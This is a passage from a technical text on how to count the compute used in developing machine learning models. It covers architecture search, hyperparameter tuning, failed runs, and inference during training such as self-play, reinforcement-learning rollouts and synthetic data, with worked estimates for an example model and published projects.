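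Comparing chip-hours would have exposed the problem. The cost table by Strubell and colleagues has two rows for the same search. One lists 32,623 hours on a single TPU v2, with emissions left blank for lack of public data on the chip's power use. The other comes to 2.2 million chip-hours on P100s. Both rows could be right only if a TPU v2 were 67 times as fast as a P100, but its peak speed is only about 2.4 times as high.

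Both estimates also leave out the searches So and colleagues ran before the main one to test their method against several alternatives. They ran each search three times. Even without the runs that started from random designs, these tests took about 6.6 billion training steps, nearly seven times as many as the main search. This compute went into developing the search method, and someone who reuses the method does not have to repeat the tests.

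### Search cost mistaken for training cost

Training the medium-sized Evolved Transformer took 1.03 × 10^19 FLOP, so the search took about 280 times as much compute. The search also used about 250 times as much energy (7.5 megawatt-hours against 30 kilowatt-hours) and produced about 1,350 times the emissions. The emissions ratio is higher because Patterson and colleagues assume that the training ran in Iowa, where Google's electricity was much cleaner than in Georgia.

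Many readers took the 284 tonnes as the emissions from training a single model. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes papers that put the training of the Evolved Transformer at more than 2 million GPU-hours and millions of dollars. Training it actually takes 120 TPU-hours and costs about $40. The papers' emissions figures were too high by a factor of about 120,000, because they repeated the original overestimate and also mistook the search for training. The summary table by Strubell and colleagues may have contributed to the confusion, because it lists the search under the heading "Training one model".

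In *Misinformation by Omission*, Strubell and co-authors (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) trace the spread of the "five cars" figure to a tweet in which one of the original paper's authors showed the table without the paper's context. In 2025 they looked at 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use, and 9% still gave the figure as the emissions from training a language model. The figure is now too low for large models. Google reports emissions of about 1,248 tonnes for training its Gemma models, and Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 models.

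### Sharing a search among later users

Patterson and colleagues also argue that a search is a one-time step. They compare it to designing an LED bulb with simulations on a supercomputer, where nobody would add the footprint of the whole simulation to that of every bulb. Developers normally search once for a type of problem and a set of possible designs, then reuse the result. Google used the Evolved Transformer in Meena, a chatbot, and Patterson and colleagues estimate that this saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions, 15 times what the search had emitted.

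That estimate assumes that Meena would have needed about 1.5 times as much energy with an ordinary transformer. On the translation task, the measured saving was 25%. The same percentage saving on Meena would be about 32 tonnes, still ten times the emissions of the search.

With small models, it takes many more training runs to recover the compute used in the search. Reaching the same translation quality takes 1.61 × 10^19 FLOP with the original transformer and 1.03 × 10^19 with the Evolved Transformer, a saving of 5.8 × 10^18 per run. At that rate, developers would have to train about 500 such models to offset the search. The 2022 paper's claim that a search saves compute overall once people train the design "more than a few times" therefore holds for models on Meena's scale, but not for the translation models used in the search. According to the paper, people often reuse published designs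 hundreds or thousands of times, which would be enough even for small models if each reuse replaced a less efficient run.

The argument is a good reason not to count the whole search toward every model, but the search compute still has to be counted. The development total of the first Evolved Transformer includes all 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP unless its developers divide the search among later models under one of the rules for shared experiments. Even if 100 models shared it equally, each share would be almost three times the compute needed to train the translation model.

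### How weight sharing cut the cost

In the searches described so far, the program trains each candidate from scratch and discards its weights after scoring it. Weight sharing avoids most of this training. The developer builds one large network, a supernet, that contains every candidate. Training one candidate also improves weights that other candidates use, so the program can score a new candidate without training it from scratch.

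ENAS, a 2018 method, combines a supernet with a controller like Zoph and Le's. DARTS, from the same year, blends all the available operations at each position in the network instead of using separate candidates during the search. Training adjusts the proportions of each blend along with the weights. When the search ends, the developer keeps the strongest operation at each position and usually retrains the resulting network from scratch.

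The number of candidates then no longer multiplies the total compute. The search takes roughly the compute needed to train one supernet and score the candidates, and the developer adds the winner's full training as before. *AutoML* reports that ENAS needed about 10 hours on one GPU and calls this nearly 1,000 times faster than Zoph and Le's search. But the survey's own figures for that search, 800 chips for 28 days, come to about 540,000 chip-hours, or 54,000 times as many. A difference in chip speed could explain only a small part of the discrepancy.

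Shared weights give only an approximate idea of how well a candidate would do on its own. David So and colleagues said they did not use ENAS or DARTS because they could not easily start those methods from the original transformer, the supernet needed too much memory at the sizes they wanted, and the best image network at the time had come from an evolutionary search. Some later searches without a supernet also used relatively little compute. Patterson and colleagues mention one at Google whose exploration took about as much compute as the final training. A rule of thumb that search takes hundreds of times as much compute as the final run would therefore be badly wrong for many models.

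### Searches led by language models

Since 2025, several groups have used language models to propose designs. The language model writes the code for a new network, so the search is no longer limited to a fixed list of options. The language model, which may have billions of parameters, also replaces a proposer of negligible size.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for finding alternatives to attention that use less compute. Language models propose each design, write and debug its code, help to score it and analyse the result. The table applies the simple rule 6 × N × D to the networks the system trained.

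| Stage | Networks | Parameters | Tokens each | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 1,773 | 20 million | 1 billion | 2.1 × 10^20 |
| Verification | About 150 | 340 million | 1 billion | 3.1 × 10^20 |
| Large-scale test | 5 | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5.9 × 10^20 |

Exploration accounts for about a fifth of these operations but took about 10,000 of the project's 20,000 GPU-hours. Very small networks tend to use chips inefficiently, and testing them also takes time. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) follows a similar plan. Its system proposed 1,162 designs and tested fewer of them at each larger size, from 14 million to 350 million parameters.

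Published totals differ in how they treat the language model's own compute. *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (2026) reports 3,171 GPU-hours for training 151 candidates and explicitly excludes the language model. Yet each round of the search called that model more than 2,000 times and trained at most 16 candidates, or more than 125 calls per trained network. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) gives about 2,400 GPU-hours and tens of millions of tokens, but the token figure is an estimate from the budget because nobody logged it systematically. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) gives only orders of magnitude because company or institutional "policy restrictions" prevented the researchers from giving exact numbers. A complete run took hundreds of GPU-hours when searching for reinforcement learning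 algorithms and thousands when searching for ways to pre-train language models.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the clearest account of the compute used to propose candidate programs. Each run produced about 6,400 candidates, for which Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash read 300 million tokens and wrote 550 million.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* puts the language model's share of the cost at about $5,400 per run at list prices. The candidates ran only on CPUs, so a count of GPU-hours for testing them would be zero.

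The compute used to propose candidates matters most when the candidates take little compute to train. Running a model takes only the forward pass, or 2 operations per active parameter for each token. The game search used about 133,000 tokens per candidate, so a proposer with 100 billion active parameters would use roughly 2.7 × 10^16 FLOP on each. One of the smallest networks in the search by Xu and colleagues took 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, so proposals at this rate would add a little over a fifth. For a candidate that took a thousand times as much compute to train, they would add about 0.02%.

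Developers can also limit how much they use the language model. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) found that language models reach strong designs quickly but soon stop finding better ones. In its method, the model therefore designs a first network and lists alternatives for its parts, and a conventional evolutionary search continues from there. The two phases test at most 320 candidates, each for no more than an hour on one GPU, and train the best eight from each phase in full.

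The compute used to run the proposer belongs in the development total, since its outputs shape the design but aren't used as training data. The compute used to train the proposer does not, because the developer would be using an existing general-purpose tool. Adding it to the total for every search that used the tool would count the same compute many times.

Now suppose that the developer of the example model ran a search for this model alone, with a language model as proposer:

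| Part of the search | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 2,000 networks × 6 × 1 billion parameters × 20 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| Larger tests | 10 networks × 6 × 10 billion parameters × 200 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Proposals | 2,000 × 133,000 tokens × 2 × 100 billion parameters | 5 × 10^19 |
| Total | | 3.6 × 10^23 |

The search adds 6% to the 6 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, bringing the running total to 6.36 × 10^24 FLOP. An outsider who assumed that all 2,000 candidates were as large as the ten in the second row and were trained for as long would estimate the search at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the pre-training compute.

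## Counting hyperparameter tuning, trial runs and failed runs

The architecture search added only 6% to the example model's pre-training compute. After settling on a design, a developer still has to choose the training settings and the mix of data, usually by training many small models and comparing the results. It may also lose large runs to crashes or bad decisions. In the open projects that have published figures, these extra runs used from one-sixth to more than five times the compute of the final runs.

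### The Green AI relation

Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, argue that researchers should judge results by efficiency as well as accuracy. They write the cost of a result as a product:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

R is the result, such as a model's score on a benchmark. E is the cost of processing one example, D is the number of training examples and H is the number of hyperparameter experiments. ∝ means "is proportional to", so doubling E, D or H doubles the cost. Schwartz and colleagues mention a DeepMind project that tried 1,500 combinations of settings for one type of language model. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) points out that papers usually report E × D and leave out H.

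Schwartz and colleagues call the relation a simplification. It ignores repeated passes through the data, and different settings can change the cost per example. The bigger problem for language models is that trial runs are usually much smaller than the final run. Suppose the developer of the example model made 200 trial runs, each with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens. Multiplying the final run's 6 × 10^24 FLOP by 201 runs gives 1.2 × 10^27. The correct figure is 1.8 × 10^25, which is 67 times lower, because each trial took only a hundredth of the final run's compute. It is safer to add up the runs one by one:

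Compute of all runs = sum over runs of (6 × active parameters × tokens processed)

### Building the total from logs

A developer with complete records can sort them as follows.

1. List every job from the first experiment to the release, with its chips, running time, model size, tokens and starting checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from which training can resume.
2. Start at the released weights and trace them back, checkpoint by checkpoint, to the beginning of training. Every stretch of training on this path belongs to the final-run total.
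3. Add the other runs made for this model to the development total. They include sweeps (sets of runs that try different values of a setting), scaling experiments (series of small models that help to predict how a large one will perform) and abandoned runs.
4. Put runs that also served other models on a separate line.
5. Compare the sum of the chip-hours with the cluster's own records. A gap means idle time or missing jobs.

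Outsiders can try this on Marin, an open project led from Stanford University. According to *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025), the project shares its experiments, hyperparameters and training logs as well as its models. The table applies the simple rule for compute to the token counts in Marin's retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model.

| Stretch of training | Tokens (trillions) | FLOP | On the path to the released weights? |
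|---|---|---|---|
| First 80,000 steps | 2.679 | 5.1 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Attempts to rescue the run | about 0.02 | 4 × 10^21 | No |
| Next 80,000 steps, with a changed design | 2.684 | 5.2 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Last phase, first attempt ("Bison") | 1.074 | 2.1 × 10^23 | No |
| Last phase, second attempt ("Mantis") | 1.074 | 2.1 × 10^23 | Yes |

The model's error kept jumping during the first stretch, and after 80,000 steps the team could no longer control it. The team rebuilt the records of the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights, and tried another optimiser, but these fixes helped only briefly. The jumps stopped after the team added a normalisation step to the attention layers and continued from the existing weights. The first stretch still counts toward the final-run total because the new design kept its weights.

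Bison does not count, even though it ran to the end. The team found that questions from a maths benchmark had got into Bison's training data and that its shuffling method was poor. The team then went back to step 160,000 and retrained the last phase.

The final-run total is therefore 6.437 trillion tokens, or 1.24 × 10^24 FLOP. Including the discarded work raises the token count by 17%, to 7.53 trillion. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) gives about 6.4 trillion tokens, which leaves out Bison. Even the larger figure is far from a full development total. The team took its data mix and most of its settings from an earlier 8-billion-parameter model, and it had also made a trial run at 70 billion parameters. The team also describes side experiments in its account of the smaller model.

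Some runs that look like tuning belong in the final-run total. The Allen Institute for AI put the 32-billion-parameter model in its open Olmo 3 family through one stage of post-training twice, at two learning rates, then merged the two sets of weights. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) lists both runs, of about 9,000 chip-hours each, among the final runs. This is correct because both contributed to the released weights.

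Crashes are harder to separate. When a run stops unexpectedly, the developer restarts it from the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. On average this wastes half the time between checkpoints:

Chip-hours lost ≈ number of crashes × half the checkpoint interval × number of chips

An open research workshop trained BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, in 2022. The workshop's report, *BLOOM* (2022), describes one or two chip failures a week and a checkpoint every three hours. That rate implies roughly 17 to 34 failures over the 118 days of training. If the run went back to its last checkpoint each time, repeated work took up between 1% and 2% of the running time. Software faults caused further stops of five to ten hours.

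Whether a final-run figure includes repeated steps and stoppages depends on the method. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) reports 1,082,990 chip-hours. That is almost exactly 384 chips for 118 days, so it must include repeated steps and most of the stoppages. The simple rule of six FLOP per parameter per training token gives 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP and counts each token once, even if the chips had to process it again. The difference is small for BLOOM, but a less stable run could lose much more compute.

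### OpenAI Five and Rerun

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, shows that a compute total can depend heavily on whether weights carry over from one version to the next. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimate its training compute at 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Over ten months they changed the network, the information it received and the version of the game more than twenty times. Each time they adapted the existing weights instead of starting again, a technique they call surgery.

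After training OpenAI Five, OpenAI trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch with the final design and game version. Rerun took 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a fifth as much as OpenAI Five, and won more than 98% of its games against it.

By the rule of tracing weights, OpenAI Five's final-run total includes all 770 petaflop/s-days, even the months of training on designs that its developers later dropped. Rerun's final-run total is only 150. But Berner and colleagues say they could not have trained Rerun without the lessons from OpenAI Five, which had used 820 petaflop/s-days by the time they switched it off. Counting all of that compute toward Rerun brings its development total to at least 970, of which the final run is 15%.

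Berner and colleagues acknowledge that if they had restarted from scratch after five months, the usual way of counting would have ignored everything before the restart, although the chips would have done the same amount of work. They also leave small studies and false starts out of both figures. The figures exclude the machines that played the training games too, so they cover only about 30% of the money spent.

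### Measured ratios for language models

BLOOM's final run produced about 37% of the emissions from all the project's computing, according to *BLOOM*. Intermediate training runs, evaluation and other work produced the remaining 63%, or 1.7 times as much as the final run. The workshop also trained five smaller versions of the model, but by the simple rule these took only 7% as much compute as the large one, so they explain little of the 63%. The ratio in FLOP was probably lower than 1.7, because the team did some of its earlier work on older chips, which tend to use more energy per operation. Meta roughly estimated that experiments and comparison runs about doubled the carbon footprint of OPT, its model of about the same size.

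The Allen Institute for AI has published more detailed measurements of its own models. For the OLMo models up to 2025, Morrison and colleagues counted 813 development runs, which used 680,000 chip-hours and 459 megawatt-hours of electricity. The final runs used 913 megawatt-hours, so development accounted for about a third of the combined electricity use.

Later papers have misquoted this result. The original abstract compares development with training, not with the sum of the two. Morrison, who also led the earlier study, wrote with colleagues in 2026 that it had found development to be about 50% of total compute. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) cites the study for the claim that trial runs can make up "at least half of the total footprint".

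The one-third share depends on how the developers sorted their runs. Their list of final runs includes six unreleased models for internal experiments, which used about 84 megawatt-hours. Counting these as development raises development's share from 33% to 40%. Its share is also higher when measured in chip-hours, at 41% (680,000 of 1.65 million), but the hours and the energy don't seem to cover the same runs. Dividing the final runs' energy by their chip-hours gives about 940 watts per chip, while an H100 can draw at most 840, even with the data centre's overhead. The hours probably leave out one model that the institute trained on another supercomputer.

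For Olmo 3, development took a much larger share. The figures below are in thousands of H100 chip-hours and cover all versions of both model sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

| Stage | Final runs | Development | Development's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1,285 | 2,790 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training (a later stage on selected data) and tests of data mixes | 62 | 2,419 | 97.5% |
| Post-training | 138 | 1,641 | 92.2% |
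| Total | 1,485 | 6,850 | 82.2% |

These figures exclude the compute for generating training data. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase since 2025 to the growing number of training stages, each with its own settings to tune. The table supports this only in part, because even within pre-training, development used more than twice as much compute as the final runs. The developers must therefore also have experimented more in that existing stage.

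Development also accounts for 80.9% of the energy that the chips used, so idle chips do not explain the high share either. Development's share of the operations could still be lower, because idle chips also draw power.

The projects measured different things, so their ratios are only roughly comparable:

| Project | Measured in | Other work compared with the final runs | What the other work includes |
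|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 32B | Tokens | 0.17 times | Discarded parts of the main run |
| OLMo, to 2025 | Energy | 0.5 times | 813 development runs |
| BLOOM | Emissions | 1.7 times | Other training runs and evaluation |
| Olmo 3 | Chip-hours | 4.6 times | Development of every training stage |
| Rerun | FLOP | 5.5 times | All of OpenAI Five's training |

An outsider can't use a standard multiplier to convert a final-run total into a development total. Applying the lowest and highest ratios to the example model's 6 × 10^24 FLOP gives a range from 7 × 10^24 to 3.9 × 10^25. The low end is unrealistic for a model without an established recipe, because it comes from Marin's figure, which leaves out nearly all of its tuning. Olmo 3 is the best guide to a current model with several stages of training, but it is a single family from a non-profit institute that publishes its research. Denain and Wu's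 estimates for whole companies also suggest a higher ratio than Marin's, though they cover work on every model a company develops.

Morrison and colleagues ask developers to publish at least their own multiplier. This would reveal little about a model's design, and a developer that already logs its jobs could calculate it in an afternoon.

### Tuning small models and transferring the settings

Developers do most of their tuning on small models to save compute. Two hundred full-size trials of the example model would take 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times as much as the same number of trials with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens. Small trials only help if their results carry over to the large model. In an ordinary network, the best learning rate changes as the layers get wider, so a rate that suits a small model can make a large one unstable.

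Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Tensor Programs V* that a developer can tune a narrow network and copy the settings to a wide one. They scale the initial weights and learning rate of each layer according to its width, which keeps the best settings about the same as the network grows. Using settings from a 40-million-parameter model, they trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model that did better than the published GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as pre-training.

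How much compute this method saves depends on how much smaller the tuned model is than the target model. In another test, Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a model with 13 million parameters and transferred the settings to BERT-large, which has 350 million. The tuning took as much compute as pre-training BERT-large once. Settings meant to stop a model from memorising its training data, such as dropout, did not transfer reliably.

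Small trials can also miss problems that appear only in a large run. Marin's settings had worked well at 8 billion parameters, and most of them carried over, but the 32-billion-parameter run became unstable. Even the trial at 70 billion parameters had not revealed the problem, because it had been stable. BLOOM's developers tried various optimiser settings to stabilise training at 104 billion parameters, but these did not help. They solved the problem by switching to a 16-bit number format with a wider range. Developers therefore still need some large trials, and a few of these can use more compute than hundreds of small ones.

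### Comparing methods after different amounts of tuning

Tuning also affects comparisons between methods. If a researcher tries 100 settings for a new method and five for the old one, the new one may win only because it had more attempts. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) propose reporting the best result to expect, on average, after any given number of trials. Researchers can calculate this from trials they have already run, so it requires no extra training.

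Suppose a researcher has made m trials with randomly chosen settings and sorted their scores from the worst, v₁, to the best, vₘ. The scores come from validation data, which the researcher keeps out of training and uses to choose between settings. The estimate is:

Expected best of k = sum over j from 1 to m of vⱼ × [(j/m)^k − ((j−1)/m)^k]

The term (j/m)^k is the chance that k random draws all come from the j lowest scores. Subtracting ((j−1)/m)^k gives the chance that the best score drawn is the j-th lowest.

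An invented method X scores 60, 70, 74 and 80 in four trials. For k = 2, the weights on these scores are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the expected best score is 75.0. Method Y, which scores 73, 74, 74 and 75, is less sensitive to its settings.

| Trials (k) | X, original formula | X, corrected | Y, original formula | Y, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| 2 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
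| 3 | 76.8 | 78.5 | 74.6 | 74.8 |

Y is better when only one trial is run, and X is better with two or more. Comparing the methods at equal compute requires multiplying the number of trials, k, by the compute per trial. If a trial of X took three times as much compute as a trial of Y, the fair comparison would be between one trial of X (71.0) and three of Y (74.6).

The corrected columns use a formula from *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020). They showed that the original estimate is too low on average for any k above 1, unless all the scores are the same, because it allows the same trial to be drawn more than once. Their formula averages the best score over every possible set of k different trials. For k = 2, method X has six such pairs, and their best scores average 76.3.

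The bias can make the worse of two models look better. In simulations based on real tuning results for two text classifiers, Tang and colleagues found that the original formula gave the wrong classifier the higher score when researchers had run 25 trials and estimated the best result of 20 to 25. They also tested a common way of calculating 95% confidence intervals for these estimates. For the best of 20 trials, the intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

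As Dodge and colleagues showed, which of two models scores better can depend on how much tuning each gets. They ran 50 trials each of a simple statistical classifier and a neural network on the task of judging the sentiment of film reviews. The simple classifier had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the neural network did better with larger budgets. They also used curves of expected score against budget to estimate how much tuning a published score would have needed. In one case the estimate was about 18 GPU-days, which the original paper had not mentioned. Of 50 papers they picked at random from a 2018 conference, none reported everything that Dodge and colleagues recommend.

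A few later papers have adopted the method. *HyperMixer* (2022), which presents a less resource-intensive alternative to the transformer, treats E, D and H separately and uses the expected best score for H. However, the formula assumes that the researcher chose the settings at random, so it doesn't apply when someone adjusts them by hand after each result. It also can't predict the best score from more trials than were recorded.

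Research on optimisers shows how much unequal tuning can affect results. Most language model developers use the optimiser AdamW, and many papers claim that a newer one reaches the same quality 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW on the smallest models, but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest.

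Much of the advantage claimed for other optimisers over AdamW came from weak tuning of AdamW. In a common set-up for a model of about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. Each optimiser needs to be tuned separately, because the best settings for one can be poor for another. Comparing optimisers partway through training can also mislead, because their ranking may change as the learning rate falls toward the end.

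Marin ran into the same difficulty when it tried to rescue its 32-billion-parameter run with Muon, a newer optimiser. The team raised the learning rate but kept AdamW's schedule to avoid tuning everything again, and the run failed. The team acknowledges that Muon probably needed more tuning, so the failure is little evidence against it.

A speedup of 1.1 saves about 9% of a training run's compute. For the example model, that is 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about nine of its trial runs. A developer who needed more trials than that to tune the new optimiser would use more compute than it saved, unless it reused the settings in later training runs.

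### Trial runs and failed runs in the example model

Each of the example model's 200 trial runs has 10 billion active parameters and 1 trillion tokens, and therefore takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Suppose the developer also abandoned one full-size run halfway through and started again from scratch. The running total is now:

| Part | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
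| Architecture search | 3.6 × 10^23 | 6.36 × 10^24 |
| 200 trial runs | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.836 × 10^25 |
| Abandoned run | 3 × 10^24 | 2.136 × 10^25 |

Pre-training is now only 28% of the total, close to its 31.5% share of chip-hours in the pre-training stage of Olmo 3. The total depends heavily on the size of the trials. If they used a twentieth of the parameters and tokens instead of a tenth, all 200 would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total would drop to 1.236 × 10^25. Resuming the abandoned run from a checkpoint a quarter of the way through pre-training would also have lowered the total, by cutting the waste from 3 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

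## Counting inference that happens during training

So far the example model has learned only from existing text. Most current models also learn from text that they or other models produce. Generating that text is inference, but the developer does it only for training. Classifying compute by what the chips are doing would exclude this inference from the training total, even though training depends on it.

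A more useful test is where the outputs go. If a model learns from its own outputs within the same run, the compute used to generate them counts toward the final-run total, because the run could not continue without them. If the developer prepares the outputs beforehand or gets them from another model, that compute counts toward the cumulative training total. Compute used to generate answers that only users see counts toward neither.

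### Self-play in AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows promising moves to a position the search has not yet examined, which the network then evaluates. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of the game.

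Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give nearly all the numbers needed to reconstruct the compute. The larger of their two networks has 79 main layers, each with 256 filters that cover 3 × 3 points and slide over a board of 19 × 19. By the formula that Sevilla and colleagues give for such layers, one layer takes:

2 × 3² × 256 inputs × 256 filters × 19² positions ≈ 4.3 × 10^8 FLOP

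The first layer has fewer inputs, so the whole network takes about 3.3 × 10^10 FLOP per evaluation. (The table of formulas on Epoch AI's estimation page has the board's dimensions squared and leaves out the filter size, which would make the result 40 times too high.)

The paper does not give the average length of a game. The blog post *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) assumes 211 moves.

| Part | Calculation | FLOP |
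|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 29 million games × 211 moves × 1,600 evaluations × 3.3 × 10^10 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Test games | 3,100 checkpoints × 400 games × 211 moves × 1,600 evaluations × 3.3 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| Updates to the weights | 3.1 million batches × 2,048 positions × 3 × 3.3 × 10^10 | 6.3 × 10^20 |

Inference accounts for 99.8% of the total. The program uses 1,600 forward passes to produce one position, while training on it once takes the equivalent of three. Even the test games used to decide whether a new version of the network would take over self-play took about 20 times as much compute as the network updates.

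The sum is 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database, gives 3.41 × 10^23. This agreement doesn't confirm the game length of 211 moves, because Epoch AI's notes use the same figure. OpenAI's 2018 post reports a 300,000-fold increase in training compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which implies about 1,700 petaflop/s-days, or 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, for AlphaGo Zero. This is a little under half the reconstructed total, which is within the factor of two or three that OpenAI aimed for. OpenAI's figure must include self-play, because the updates alone come to only 7 petaflop/s-days.

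The reconstruction may be somewhat too high because AlphaGo Zero kept part of its search from one move to the next, and its larger version could also reuse evaluations when different orders of moves led to the same position. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which presents the Go program KataGo, takes 20% off its estimate for a similar program to account for such reuse. The same discount would lower the estimate for AlphaGo Zero's self-play to 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP and leave inference's share almost unchanged.

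Hardware figures also suggest that self-play used most of the compute. The 2018 blog post calculates from the time per move that DeepMind's smaller, three-day run needed about 6,380 of Google's TPU chips to play the games, while the updates ran on 64 GPUs. For AlphaZero, the successor described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs for self-play and 64 newer ones for training.

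A total for AlphaGo Zero's training has to include the compute used to generate its games, because anyone who wanted to repeat the training would have to generate them too. AlexNet's total, by contrast, does not include the work of the people who took and labelled its photographs. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games, which took no compute to produce, and the self-taught player overtook it within a day. Because the compute needed to produce data depends on where the data comes from, a comparison of how efficiently two networks learn from given data should count only the compute used for the updates.

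The same method gives about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP for the three-day run. DeepMind used the resulting network to tune the search settings for the larger run, so the three-day run counts as a trial run and adds about 8% to the larger network's development total.

### Rollouts in reinforcement learning

Language models now learn in a similar way. The model makes several attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. For a model with N active parameters:

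Compute ≈ 2 × N × tokens generated + 6 × N × tokens trained on

The model first writes the attempts, which takes a forward pass for each token. The training software then runs the finished text through the network again, forward and backward. If the developer trains once on every attempt, the total is 8N per token, the figure given in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026).

Suppose the developer of the example model gives it 1 million prompts, with 64 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt. That makes 6.4 × 10^11 tokens. Generating them takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and the updates take 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which together equal about 8.5% of the pre-training compute.

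Developers often discard some attempts before the update. Methods that compare attempts at the same prompt, for example, learn nothing from a prompt where every attempt gets the same score. The effect on the total depends on what the developer holds fixed:

| Case | Generation (10^23 FLOP) | Updates (10^23 FLOP) | Total (10^23 FLOP) | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 attempts kept | 1.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 | 8.5% |
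| 64 generated, 32 kept | 1.28 | 1.92 | 3.20 | 5.3% |
| 128 generated, 64 kept | 2.56 | 3.84 | 6.40 | 10.7% |

The number of tokens a model trained on does not show how many it generated. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) therefore counts sampled tokens and updated tokens separately, and includes rejected samples.

Papers also differ in which passes they count. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds a forward pass through a reference model, usually a frozen earlier copy used to keep the trained model from drifting too far from it. This raises the total to 10N FLOP per token, and the example model's reinforcement learning to 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A judge model of the same size that processed every attempt would add another 2N per token. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) counts only the answer tokens for generation, but both prompt and answer tokens for the update.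 Including 2,000-token prompts would increase the compute for the example model's updates by 20%.

Generation's share of chip time can be quite different from its share of operations. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), which estimates training costs for a small model, assumes a lower utilisation for rollouts than for updates because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Suppose the example model's developer reached 10% utilisation in generation and 40% in the updates on H100 chips. Generation would then take about 14,800 chip-days and the updates 11,100, so generation would account for a quarter of the operations but 57% of the chip time. Reinforcement learning as a whole would take 15% as much chip time as pre-training. An outsider who assumed 40% utilisation for all the reinforcement learning chip-days would overestimate its operations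 by 75%.

Comparing methods by their number of updates or input tokens can hide most of the inference done during training. *RLP* (2025) brings rollouts into pre-training. The model writes out a thought before predicting the next piece of text, and earns a reward if the thought helped. The paper compares this method with ordinary training on the same 170 million input tokens, and with ordinary training given enough extra tokens to match the compute. The second comparison is fairer. Quadrupling the number of rollouts per example from 8 to 32 brought no gain, with average benchmark scores of 41.95% and 41.75% respectively.

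### Synthetic data and discarded samples

Synthetic data is training material that a model has written, labelled or rewritten. If 1 trillion of the example model's 10 trillion pre-training tokens came from a teacher model with 100 billion active parameters, writing them took 2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3.3% of pre-training compute. The 6 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training already includes training the example model on these tokens.

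Published totals often leave out this inference. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper v3 on 5 million hours of audio, 4 million of which an earlier version of Whisper had labelled. *Compute-intensive models* lists 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP for Whisper v3, which covers two training passes over all the audio but not the labelling. If labelling each hour took one forward pass through a network of the same size, labelling all 4 million hours added about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 13% of the listed total.

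It is harder to decide how to treat samples the developer discards. If only a quarter of the teacher's output passed the quality filter, the teacher had to generate 4 trillion tokens to yield 1 trillion, which took 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

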